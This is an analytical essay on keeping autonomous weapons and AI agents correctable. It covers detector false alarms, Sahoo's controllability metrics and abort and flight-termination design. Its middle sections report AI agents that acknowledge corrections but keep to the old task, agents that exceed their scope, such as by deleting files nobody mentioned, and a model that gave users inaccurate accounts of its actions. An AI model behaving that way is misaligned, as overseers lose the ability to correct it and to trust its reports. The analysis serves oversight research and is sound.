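Where no inequality is available, a detector has to estimate how likely an error is, and it will sometimes be wrong. How much this matters depends heavily on how rare the errors are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a force carries out 1,000 engagements and that 5 of them are aimed at the wrong target. A detector catches 95 percent of errors and falsely flags 5 percent of sound engagements, which sounds very good. The numbers of alarms are then

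- real: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- false: 0.05 × 995 = 49.75

That makes about 55 alarms, of which about 5, or 9 percent, are real. The detector is accurate in both respects, but there are 199 sound engagements for every wrong one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The chance that an engagement is wrong rises from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 11 if the alarm sounds, and falls to roughly 1 in 3,800 if it does not. For the parked truck, an alarm is plenty of reason to take a second look, as long as there is time.

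False alarms can teach operators to ignore real ones. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right more than nine times in ten, and may see a dozen or more false alarms before a real one. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people also tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, so each error quickly erodes their trust. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers made avoiding false alarms central to the system. Even rare false recoveries could far outnumber real saves. If 600 jets each flew 200 times a year (an invented figure), one false recovery in every thousand flights would mean 120 a year, compared with fewer than two real saves a year on AFRL's earlier count.

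Reducing the alarms can make operators complacent. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, list long stable periods with few critical decisions among the causes of complacency. With one error in 200 engagements, an operator may go weeks without seeing an error. Cowen and Williams recommend practice with simulated critical events, and they prefer to keep a person in the loop rather than on it, except where there is almost no time to respond.

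How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm an unnecessary halt does. Hobbs and colleagues compare a fighter, where a needless manoeuvre can ruin the mission, with a lift, where doors that reopen needlessly are tolerable because people can usually take the stairs. An attack on a parked truck is more like the lift. If the crew halted the attack at every alarm, they would lose about ten sound attacks for each wrong one prevented, and a commander worried about killing civilians might well accept that. If a ship's last defence against missiles were halted as readily, the ship could be sunk.

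The detector's two rates come from tests, and conditions in war may differ. The table shows variations on the example, and all its figures are invented.

| Situation | Wrong engagements per 1,000 | Errors caught | Sound engagements flagged | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Errors with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 5 | 95% | 5% | 55 | 9% | about 0.25 |
| Dust storm, unlike the training images | 5 | 60% | 20% | 202 | 1.5% | 2 |
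| Enemy decoys built to look familiar | 50 | 10% | 5% | 53 | 10% | 45 |
| Two independent detectors, both must flag | 5 | 90% | 0.25% | 7 | 64% | about 0.5 |

In the dust storm, the operator notices that something has changed because the alarms nearly quadruple. The decoys are more dangerous because 45 wrong engagements go ahead without a warning, while the number of alarms and the share that turn out to be real stay about the same. A steady alarm rate is therefore no evidence that the detector still works. Forces need to check some of the engagements that raised no alarm, using evidence that did not pass through the same software.

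Requiring two detectors to agree greatly improves the figures, but only if the detectors fail independently. Two programs that examine the same photograph do not fail independently, and neither do two horizon displays that share a faulty power supply.

### Corrections that hide a fault

Annett and Giordano also want systems to reconfigure themselves when something fails. This keeps a mission going, but it can hide the problem from the operator. Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat that must hold its position to launch a weapon. Seaweed fouls the propeller, and the software compensates by raising the engine's power. The operator's screen shows the boat exactly where it should be. As the seaweed builds up, the power rises further, until the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly drifts off. Cowen and Williams call automation that fails this way "brittle".

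The change may be even harder to notice with recognition software. If a munition's camera ices over and it switches to radar, the box around the truck stays on the screen. But the radar may be unable to tell a boom from a launch tube, so the operator is relying on a label that the system can no longer check. Switching to a backup can also make things worse. Military Times reports that when the Thunderbirds pilot switched the failing engine to its secondary control, the engine went out.

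Cowen and Williams would keep automatic correction but have the system tell the operator at once that it is compensating, and how fast the compensation is growing. For the boat, a useful display would show the engine power needed to stay in place, for example 60 percent an hour ago and 85 percent now, so that the operator can see how much reserve is left while the position still looks perfect. As the reserve shrinks, they would have the system hand work back to people step by step instead of carrying on until it fails.

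If a run-time monitor blocks a bad command and returns control a second later, it can keep correcting a failing controller for hours without anyone noticing. Auto GCAS notifies the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and records data on each one. A weapon's monitor should do the same, and after several interventions in one flight it should keep the backup in control until a person has found out why they were needed.

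## Will an AI agent carry out a correction?

A drone that follows waypoints stores a list of coordinates, and a correction replaces one of them. The operator can read the list back to confirm that the change arrived. The drone then flies to the new point unless something breaks.

An AI agent receives a correction in words, such as "leave the crossing and watch the bridge". A language model interprets the words along with other information, such as the original mission, sensor reports and its own notes. It then writes a new plan and carries it out with tools such as cameras and radios. The correction can fail at any of these steps even when the communications link works. The model may apply "leave the crossing" to only one camera, or the new plan may keep half of the old one because earlier reports made the crossing look important. The agent may also acknowledge the order but carry on as before.

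### Adjust, redirect, take over or stop

A person who sees an agent going wrong can correct it by adjusting it, redirecting it or taking over, or can halt it. To adjust an agent, for example by raising the confidence it needs before it reports a launcher, the operator must foresee what else the new setting will change. To redirect it, she must state a new aim in words that leave little room for misreading. Taking over requires less foresight but constant attention, because she steers the camera or the aircraft herself. To halt it, she only has to judge that something is wrong.

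*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions by mental effort: pausing a system takes the least, taking over takes more, and changing its data, thresholds or rules takes more still. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions but did not test it. It seems plausible for an attack, where an operator may have only ten seconds to act and should not spend them thinking about thresholds.

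Taking over and halting, the two easiest interventions, also depend least on the agent. Taking over bypasses the agent's planning if the manual controls do not run through the planning software, and a halt bypasses it if the cutoff is outside the agent. Redirecting works only if the agent interprets the order correctly.

Herrmann distinguishes interventions from emergency stops because an intervention lapses after a while and the system resumes its work. For example, lorry drivers sometimes switch off automatic braking when cars cut in ahead of them, then forget to switch it back on, so a button that suspends it briefly would be safer. A paused weapon, however, should not resume its attack by itself. If an operator pauses an attack on a truck because a school bus has stopped beside it, the bus may still be there a minute later.

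Stopping a model's reasoning is also different from stopping its actions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) distinguishes a hard interruption, which forces the model to answer at once, from asking it to hurry or changing its task. Even a hard interruption produces an answer, and a targeting agent's answer could be a recommendation based on half-finished reasoning. A halt therefore has to block the agent's tools too.

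### Six ways to lose control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to measure whether military AI agents remain under control. Sahoo, a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, lists six failures and gives each a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The examples in the table are not Sahoo's.

| Failure | Example | Measure | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
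| Interpretive divergence | "Watch the truck" becomes "follow the truck out of the area" | 1 − average distance between the intended and actual meaning of orders | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges "leave the truck" but keeps a camera on it | Correction Impact Ratio ÷ target, capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | The agent still reports a launcher after an analyst has identified a crane | 1 − largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence ÷ maximum gap | 0.6 |
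| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo | 1 − irreversibility used ÷ budget | 0.3 |
| State divergence | After two hours, the operator thinks the agent is still on its first plan | 1 − time since the last confirmed status report ÷ maximum time | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | One faulty drone leads the others to treat their neighbours as compromised and resist corrections | Share of the group that responds and follows its orders | 0.7 |

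The second measure bears most directly on corrections. Sahoo defines it as

Correction Impact Ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour.

Suppose a drone spends all its camera time on a truck and the operator orders it to look elsewhere. If the drone moves 40 percent of that time away from the truck, the ratio of actual to ordered change is 0.4. Before buying a system, a government's procurement agency would test it in simulated missions and require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

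Sahoo's definition measures the change in behaviour as a distance, which has no direction, so a drone that turned ten degrees right after an order to turn ten degrees left would score a perfect 1.0. A better measure would be how far the drone's new behaviour is from the behaviour the operator ordered. The pass mark of 0.9 also makes little sense for a single munition, which either breaks off before the point of no return or does not. It could instead mean that the munition must obey at least 90 percent of abort orders in tests, though a force might want a higher figure.

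The irreversibility budget limits how much irreversible action an agent can take without a person's approval. Engineers score each use of a tool from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for transmitting a weapons release. The agent adds up the scores and must pause for approval once the total reaches a limit that the commander has set. This works well against many small steps, since a hundred radio messages at 0.05 each would use up a budget of 5.0. But under this rule alone, an armed drone with the same budget could transmit five weapons releases before it had to pause, so an armed agent would need a separate rule that a person must approve every action with a score of 1.

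### One score and five levels

Sahoo combines the six measures into a Control Quality Score, which is simply the lowest of them:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆).

Taking the lowest score is cautious, because a good average would hide the problem if an agent understood every order perfectly but followed none of them.

The score determines how much the agents may do. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and from 0.6 to 0.8 the commander checks on the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 they may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they may only hold position and protect themselves, and a person must authorise anything else. Below 0.2 they adopt a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. Sahoo wants software outside the agent to enforce these limits, much as a run-time monitor does, so that the agent's planning cannot override them.

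### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and the group has a joint budget of 25.0, so the group reaches its limit before all eight drones can use up their own budgets.

At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept the data with high confidence, although the operator has not endorsed the finding. At minute 28 the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply fully. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the area.

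The score falls far enough to restrict all eight drones to reversible actions. At minute 33 the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target to a neutral value, and the drone rebuilds them from sources that operators have verified. An audit traces the false data to one sensor feed and flags that feed for the whole group. By minute 45 the mission is back to normal.

Some of the published scores do not follow from the formulas. The last column below assumes a Correction Impact Ratio target of 1.0 throughout and no addition to the irreversibility budget.

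| Minute | Event | Sahoo's score | Lowest measure in Sahoo's figures | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | 0.92 | Correction impact | 0.92 |
| 23 | False data arrive | 0.64 | Belief gap | 0.64 |
| 28 | One drone partly follows the correction | 0.58 | Belief gap | 0.40 |
| 33 | Commander resets its beliefs | 0.71 | Budget left | 0.71 |
| 45 | Scheduled check | 0.86 | Not given | 0.71 at most |

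The problem at minute 28 is the target by which Sahoo divides the ratio. The drone's ratio of 0.4 becomes a measure of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. But the ratios of 0.92 at minute 0 and 0.88 at minute 33 stay the same, which implies a target of 1.0. With a target of 1.0 throughout, the measure and the score at minute 28 would both be 0.40, the lowest value at which the drones could still take reversible actions freely. A lower score would have confined them to holding position.

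The target may be meant to vary with the size of the correction, since 0.6 is also the pass mark for moderate corrections. But the reading at minute 33 came from a control probe, a trivial order sent to check whether an agent still responds, and it would be odd to hold the most trivial orders to the highest standard. A target of 0.6 throughout would be consistent but too lenient. The alert for this measure sounds below 0.6, so it would not sound until the ratio fell below 0.36, when a drone was ignoring almost two thirds of an order.

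The published score of 0.58 comes from the gap in beliefs, not from the drone that failed to comply. With the same gap, the score would have been 0.58 even if every drone had obeyed in full. Sahoo writes that the score "reflected the compound effect" of the two problems, but the score is the lowest of six measures and leaves out the other five. A commander would need to see all six, which Sahoo's dashboard does at least display.

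The drones could score 0.86 at minute 45 only if they had received more irreversibility budget, because they had 71 percent left at minute 33 and a running total of irreversible actions cannot go down. Sahoo allows commanders to add budget, but the scenario doesn't mention an addition, and without one the mission would have stayed under closer monitoring. Even a perfectly obedient drone's score will fall on a long mission as it uses its budget, so a low score may reflect only the irreversible actions it has taken.

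The share of drones that respond and follow their orders is also wrong at minute 28. It stays at 1.0 but should be 0.875, because one of the eight isn't following its orders. This is a smaller error, and correcting it would not have changed the score.

### What the framework can and cannot do

These errors are easy to fix, but measuring what an operator meant is harder. Before deployment, a panel can write down the intended meaning of each test order and compare it with what the agent did. There is no such panel during a mission. In the scenario, the measure drifts from 0.95 to 0.91, with no explanation of how anyone obtained either number. Operators would have to record what they meant by every order, and a program would have to compare that record with the agent's interpretation. The program could misread the order too. Sahoo lists the design of this comparison among the framework's limitations.

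The belief measure has a different weakness, because it treats every disagreement as a loss of control. Suppose the agent correctly identifies a crane but the operator is sure it is a launcher. The score falls, and the operator may reset a correct belief. Sahoo requires the agent to flag the disagreement and show its evidence, then defer to an explicit order unless the order would break a built-in safety rule. As with a run-time monitor, deference is right for an order to halt, but a second person should check an order to attack.

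An enemy might also try to lower the score, since a low score restricts the drones. Sahoo acknowledges this and calls for tests against it.

In the surveillance scenario, five minutes pass between the false data and the correction, another five before the reset, and twelve more before the mission returns to normal. Those delays are acceptable for a drone watching a river, but not for a munition a few seconds from its target. Even measuring what share of its sensor time a drone has moved would take longer than those few seconds.

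The framework's great advantage is that it makes control testable. Sahoo sets a pass mark, which the SYNTHComm essays and the Pentagon's directive do not. In simulated missions, with and without false data, the agent must carry out at least nine tenths of every large correction. A procurement office could write this requirement into a contract. Anyone can also check the framework's arithmetic, and doing so reveals the mistakes described above.

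### Agents that received corrections

Sahoo's framework has no supporting field data, and the closest measurements come from ordinary computer tasks. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave six language models 165 tasks on websites and interrupted each task partway through. Each interruption added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the original request or withdrew a condition.

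The tests in which the user corrects a mistake are the closest to a military correction. In these, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached the right goal in 89 of the 165 tasks (54 percent), and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, did so in 29. In a related test, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user named a new starting point. An agent that failed could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the route form and report times for the wrong journey, much as the drone accepted its order but kept looking at the crossing.

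Success rose quickly over the first ten or so actions after an interruption and then levelled off. If military agents behave similarly, an operator who sees no change after several steps should take over or stop the agent instead of repeating the order.

Zou and colleagues did not run the same tasks with the correct request from the start, so some failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The paper reports that smaller models perform worse after late interruptions, but that finding needs checking because the paper's table gives two models identical results at three of the four timings.

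*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a problem close to Sahoo's belief resistance. Agents in simulated physical environments showed "belief inertia", keeping an earlier belief despite explicit observations against it. Making the agents estimate, verify and update their beliefs as they worked reduced the problem, although the tests that relied on prompts alone used mainly one model. This remedy would not have helped Sahoo's drones, because their observations were false to begin with. An operator who sees an agent persist in a mistake therefore has to find out whether it is ignoring accurate observations or relying on false ones.

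### Agents that exceed their scope

An agent that stays within its orders needs fewer corrections. Agents do this fairly well when someone has written the limits down. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on decisions that followed from an explicit policy, and they scored between 97.3 and 100 percent. Results were worse when users had left the limits unstated. All ten models in the main study stopped to ask permission less often when they carried out a task than when they judged someone else's proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. A force should therefore test what an agent does with its tools and give little weight to its answers about what it would do.

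*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that write and manage software. When a harmless request included a statement of what the agent could touch, the product Claude Code never went beyond those limits. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs, for example by deleting files that the user had not mentioned. The software around the model mattered even more. The same model overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the product that ran it, and the product that asked before continuing had the lowest rates. These results support stating a military agent's limits in every order and enforcing them outside the model.

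Explicit limits do not always work, however. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside the permitted scope even after testers had spelled it out, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that the tasks were simulated.

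OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The model also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks.

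These systems were general-purpose agents with wide access to computers, not weapons. A military agent could be limited to a few tools and a fixed area, which would leave it fewer ways to overstep. The error rates therefore do not measure how often a targeting agent would exceed its orders. Most munitions in use today do not run on language models.

The trade-off that Jain describes probably applies to military agents too. Armed forces will want agents that keep going through bad weather, jamming and lost sensors. Training that rewards this persistence may also make an agent more likely to stick to its original task when a correction conflicts with it. Buyers should therefore test persistence and correction together, because an agent could become more persistent while getting worse at accepting corrections.

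An agent's inaccurate reports can also distort the Correction Impact Ratio. In Sahoo's scenario, the third drone acknowledged its order, and only a measurement of its sensor time revealed that it had not complied. If that measurement had come from the drone's own report, the ratio could have been 1.0. The data for the ratio should therefore come from instruments that the agent cannot write to, such as the camera's pointing log or another sensor's record of the aircraft's position.

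## How is a mission halted, and what if the link is lost?

An AI agent can misread a correction, which is a good reason to put the mission cutoff outside the agent. The order to halt must still travel from a person to the weapon, usually by radio and often within range of an enemy's jammers.

### From order to effect

Suppose a loitering munition is flying towards the truck with the rocket launcher when a school bus stops beside it. The supervisor sees the bus and presses the abort button. Five things then have to happen:

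1. Authenticate. The control station attaches a code that only someone with the right key can produce, and the munition will check it. Otherwise the enemy could send abort orders too. The message also needs a serial number, or the enemy could record a genuine order and replay it during the next attack.
2. Transmit. The order goes out directly or through a relay or satellite. A relay extends the range but adds delay and another part that can fail.
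3. Receive. The munition picks the signal out of noise and jamming, perhaps while turning or diving with its antenna pointing the wrong way.
4. Execute. It turns away or makes its warhead safe while it still has room to do so.
5. Confirm. It reports that it has broken off.

If no confirmation of an abort order arrives, the supervisor cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost. She should send the order again, so repeating it must be harmless. A button that switched between "abort" and "resume" would be dangerous, because a second press to make sure the order got through could restart the attack.

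The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose that someone detects the problem in time in 90 percent of cases, that the link carries the order in 70 percent, and that the munition carries it out before the point of no return in 95 percent. If these are independent, the chance that the halt works is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60.

Of the attacks that should stop, 60 percent would stop. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 67 percent, while a link that worked 95 percent of the time would raise it to 81 percent.

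The three stages are unlikely to be independent, since jamming that blocks the order may also spoil the video in which the supervisor would have seen the bus. With these three inputs, the halt must work between 55 percent of the time, if the failures never coincide, and 70 percent, if they coincide as often as possible. A wrong input can cause a larger error than ignoring this dependence. If the link works 70 percent of the time in training but only 20 percent near an enemy jammer, the halt works 17 percent of the time there.

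### Ways to stop an attack

| Means | When it can work | Link to the weapon | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | Before launch or arming | Not needed if the weapon waits for approval | A target that may escape |
| Diverting or waving off | Until some point in the final approach | Needed for an order | A live weapon that must go somewhere |
| Disarming | Until just before impact | Needed unless automatic | A weapon that still hits with its full weight |
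| Self-destruction | In flight | Needed unless automatic | Falling debris |
| Recall | While there is fuel to return | Needed unless preset | An intact weapon that has to land near people |
| Shutting down a system or swarm | Depends on each member | Needed to every member | Anything already in the air, and perhaps a gap in the defences |

Withholding approval is the most dependable of these, because nothing happens unless someone acts. Nuclear forces rely on it heavily. Permissive action links require someone to enter the correct code before a warhead arms, as War on the Rocks explains. The US Air Force also requires safeguards in nuclear software that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable, according to the Arms Control Association.

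Among conventional weapons, the Switchblade 600 has a human check before arming and another in flight. A person must complete an arming sequence and can then cancel the attack "within seconds of impact", according to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*. This is more believable than the maker's other claim, that operators can abort at any time. Operators might abort because non-combatants are too close to the target, according to Seapower. According to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2026), the current version keeps the abort feature and lets operators attack targets more than 100 kilometres away by handing the munition over or relaying its signals. At that distance, an abort order also depends on the relay.

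The Tomahawk cruise missile gained a comparable capability with the Block IV version, which entered service in 2004. The earlier generation was fire-and-forget, except that the missile could abort its own mission if its chance of destroying the target was too low, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2005). That check protected people near the target only incidentally, because it would not stop a missile that was likely to hit the wrong building. Block IV has a two-way satellite link, and operators can redirect it to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to any GPS coordinates, according to the U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021). Redirecting a missile to open sea would amount to a halt. The missile also reports on its own health during flight, according to DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, which helps with confirmation.

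In a 2015 test, a destroyer launched a Block IV missile that photographed the ground and sent the image to fleet headquarters. The Arizona Daily Star, relying on the manufacturer's account, reports that controllers in Bahrain then gave the missile a new aim point on an island off southern California, which it hit. Distance alone therefore does not prevent a halt if the satellite link works and the flight is long enough.

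Halting a swarm is harder because every member has to receive the order. If each of eight drones has a 70 percent chance of receiving a single transmission, the chance that all eight receive it is 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. Sending the order three times would raise the chance to about 80 percent if each attempt were independent, but a jammer that blocks the first attempt will probably block the next two. Drones could also pass the order to one another, which would help when the link is weak, but an enemy who forged one order could then stop the whole swarm.

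### The cutoff on test ranges

Most of these halts use the weapon's ordinary radio and flight computer, so a fault in either can disable the weapon's controls and its cutoff together. To avoid this, US test ranges require a missile that might reach a populated area to carry a separate flight termination system, built to end the flight whatever else has gone wrong. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) contains the rules.

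The system must work even if every other system on the vehicle fails, so it has its own power source. It normally has two sets of components, mounted apart so that one failure cannot disable both. Drones may use a single independent system, with the ordinary control link as a backup, but the control link must be unable to override the independent system.

To terminate a flight by radio, an officer sends an arm command and then a terminate command. The receiver acts on the second only if it has processed the first, which protects against stray signals. The radio signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than reliable operation requires, across 95 percent of the directions around the vehicle. Termination cannot be undone, since it may break open a rocket motor or move an aircraft's control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. The range's safety staff, who have no stake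 in finishing the test, operate the controls, and the people whose missile is flying may not activate the system without their approval.

The required reliability is 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3,000 terminations in a row without a failure, since

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 when n ≥ 2,995.

Destroying 3,000 missiles to prove that the system works is impractical, so the standard relies on design rules, tests of every component beyond the conditions expected in flight, and checks of the whole system before launch. US rules for commercial launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) used the same figure. Armed forces could also apply this method to a weapon's cutoff, though they could not predict from range tests how often an enemy would jam the signal.

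Many space launches now do without the human officer. With the old method, sending the command took so long that the officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and a mistake could destroy a sound rocket, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. A presentation published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2019), describes the autonomous system as a self-contained onboard unit that compares satellite and inertial navigation data with preset rules and decides by itself whether to destroy the vehicle. A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched on 19 February 2017 was the first to use it as the main destruct system, after it had run in the background on several flights, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*.

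One reason for replacing radio commands with autonomous flight termination is cost. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, a Space Force commander estimated that a launch needs about 16 range systems with radio commands and about five with autonomous termination. But ground transmitters can no longer terminate the flight on autonomous launches, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety*. Defense Daily reports that the main US space launch ranges will support radio termination for existing test programmes only until October 2030. After that, programmes that need it must supply their own.

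Removing the person makes sense for a rocket because the decision to terminate depends on where the rocket is going, which an autonomous cutoff can judge better than an officer with 2.5 seconds to act. A cutoff could also enforce a weapon's search area, but it would not detect a school bus. The Range Commanders Council allows an autonomous system to supplement radio termination or, with specific approval, to replace it. For a weapon that attacks near civilians, supplementing radio termination is better than replacing it.

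### Why combat weapons rarely carry one

A missile often loses its independent cutoff when it enters service. American nuclear missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that an officer could set off by radio, but Strategic Air Command refused to put them on operational missiles. It feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in mid-flight, according to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*.

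Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that a system for destroying missiles after launch could be made secure against enemy use and would protect against accidental or unauthorised launches. Modern conventional weapons partly support Frankel, because Switchblades and Tomahawks already accept orders that would ruin an attack if an enemy could forge them. But an enemy who broke a Switchblade's code might only save some trucks from attack, while one who broke the code for a nuclear force could disarm a country. Even a very small chance of that might outweigh the benefit of stopping an accidental launch, which is also very unlikely.

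Another objection is that an enemy may recover an unexploded munition and study its receiver. Each weapon should therefore have its own key, which complicates issuing and transferring keys. The duplicate receivers, batteries and antennas also add weight, which may hardly matter on a large missile but takes the place of fuel or explosive on a munition that a soldier carries. Finally, an army in battle can't count on clear frequencies or nearby transmitters, as a test range can.

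These objections count against putting a full copy of the range system in every weapon, but much less against applying its principles. Even a small munition could have a separate circuit that the targeting software cannot override and that keeps the warhead safe unless several conditions are met.

### What a weapon does without its link

Designers must decide what a weapon does when it loses contact. There are four common kinds of lost-link behaviour:

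- Continue. The weapon completes the attack or keeps searching, and nobody can call it off.
- Loiter. It circles and waits for the link to return. This keeps both options open but uses fuel, so the designer must also choose what happens when the fuel runs low.
- Return. It flies to a preset place. It needs navigation that survives jamming, and it may lead the enemy to its operators.
- Disarm. It makes its warhead safe and comes down, or destroys itself.

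Test ranges put safety ahead of saving the vehicle. A drone without an autopilot must become unable to fly if it loses its control link, and one with an autopilot must stay inside the cleared area. Some termination receivers listen for a continuous signal and end the flight if it is absent for longer than a set time. With these receivers, jamming causes a halt instead of preventing one. Some working vehicles are lost as a result, and the Range Commanders Council requires their owners to accept that risk formally. To reduce the risk, engineers can connect two receivers so that neither acts on a lost signal until both have lost it.

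If the loitering munition used the same rule, halts would work more often. Suppose that it breaks off successfully in 95 percent of the cases in which it loses the link. The chance of stopping a wrong attack rises to

0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.88.

But a lost link gives no information about the target. In the earlier example of 1,000 engagements, of which 5 are wrong, stopping by default would prevent about 4.4 wrong attacks instead of 3. It would also abandon about 284 sound attacks, or roughly 200 for each additional wrong one prevented.

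The exchange is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least 200 times as bad as a lost opportunity. As with false alarms, that may be true for a parked truck but not for a ship's defence against missiles. If the weapon stops by default when the link is lost, the enemy can protect the truck by jamming the link, and the army will lose far more than 284 attacks. If the weapon continues by default, jamming removes the power to halt it, and nobody can carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack.

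Nayak, Malik and colleagues (*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, 2026) score the power to override a cyber weapon at 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort order needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if abort is always available. On that scale, most munitions with a wave-off would get about 0.5. The score does not capture what a weapon does when the link is lost, although two munitions with the same unreliable channel can do opposite things.

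A reasonable compromise is to let a person's approval expire after a set interval. If the link fails 5 seconds before impact, the munition could continue, because the supervisor's last view of the target is still a fair guide, but if it fails 90 seconds before, the munition should break off and loiter. The interval could be long for a launcher in an empty valley and close to zero for one in a town.

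### Jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links of small attack drones. The link is often weakest in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. To counter this, some drones unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot block the cable, so the operator can still see the video and turn the drone away, but it limits range and can snag or break. Other drones use autonomous final guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the link fails.

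Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These are broad estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but an army at war would find it hard to turn down even half that improvement.

Manufacturers are building the same capability into standard products. New Switchblade versions announced in October 2025 can detect, classify and track people, vehicles and ships with onboard systems, even where communications are poor, according to Seapower (2025). They keep the wave-off feature and encrypted links, and their maker says hundreds of combat engagements shaped the design. The Block 2 datasheet also lists a radio that networks with other radios, which can give an order more than one route. These measures keep the link working for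 longer, but the operator still cannot wave off an attack without it, and onboard tracking is most useful when the link is lost.

A person still chooses the target, so final guidance affects command mainly by making the point of no return earlier. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre. If the link fails at the start of that kilometre, the operator can no longer halt the strike, even if a bus reaches the target before the drone does.

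The next step would be software that also finds a new target if the first one disappears. An operator who approved one truck would then have approved whatever the software selected in its place, and could not object without a link. A force could allow tracking but forbid switching targets by requiring the drone to disarm if it loses the object the operator marked.

### Cutoffs that need no link

Limits on time and area, such as those the Pentagon's directive requires, still work when the link is lost. A limit on target type, such as allowing attacks only on sources of radar signals, rules out many mistakes but does not stop an attack on a radar beside a hospital. A time limit is the hardest of these for an enemy to interfere with, since an area limit depends on the drone knowing its position, and false satellite signals can mislead it.

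Long before anyone worried about AI, lawmakers wrote rules for what mines must do once control of them is lost. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they have missed their mark.

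Amended Protocol II of 1996, which belongs to the same treaty framework as the UN talks on autonomous weapons, has a stricter standard for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or guns scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Of 1,000 mines, then, at most 100 may survive the first mechanism and at most 1 may survive both. The backup has to deal with 99 of the remaining 100:

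0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

This failure rate is the same as on the test ranges, though the protocol does not require the same statistical confidence. Two ordinary mechanisms are enough if they fail independently. A battery that runs down is a particularly good backup because the mine stops working when it loses power, without another part having to act.

A loitering munition could follow the same pattern, with a timer that ends the search and a warhead circuit that loses its charge soon afterwards. The periods would have to be much shorter, since 30 days is too long for a weapon that flies for half an hour. Such a cutoff would still not prevent a strike if a bus stopped beside the truck before the time ran out.

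### When a halt does harm

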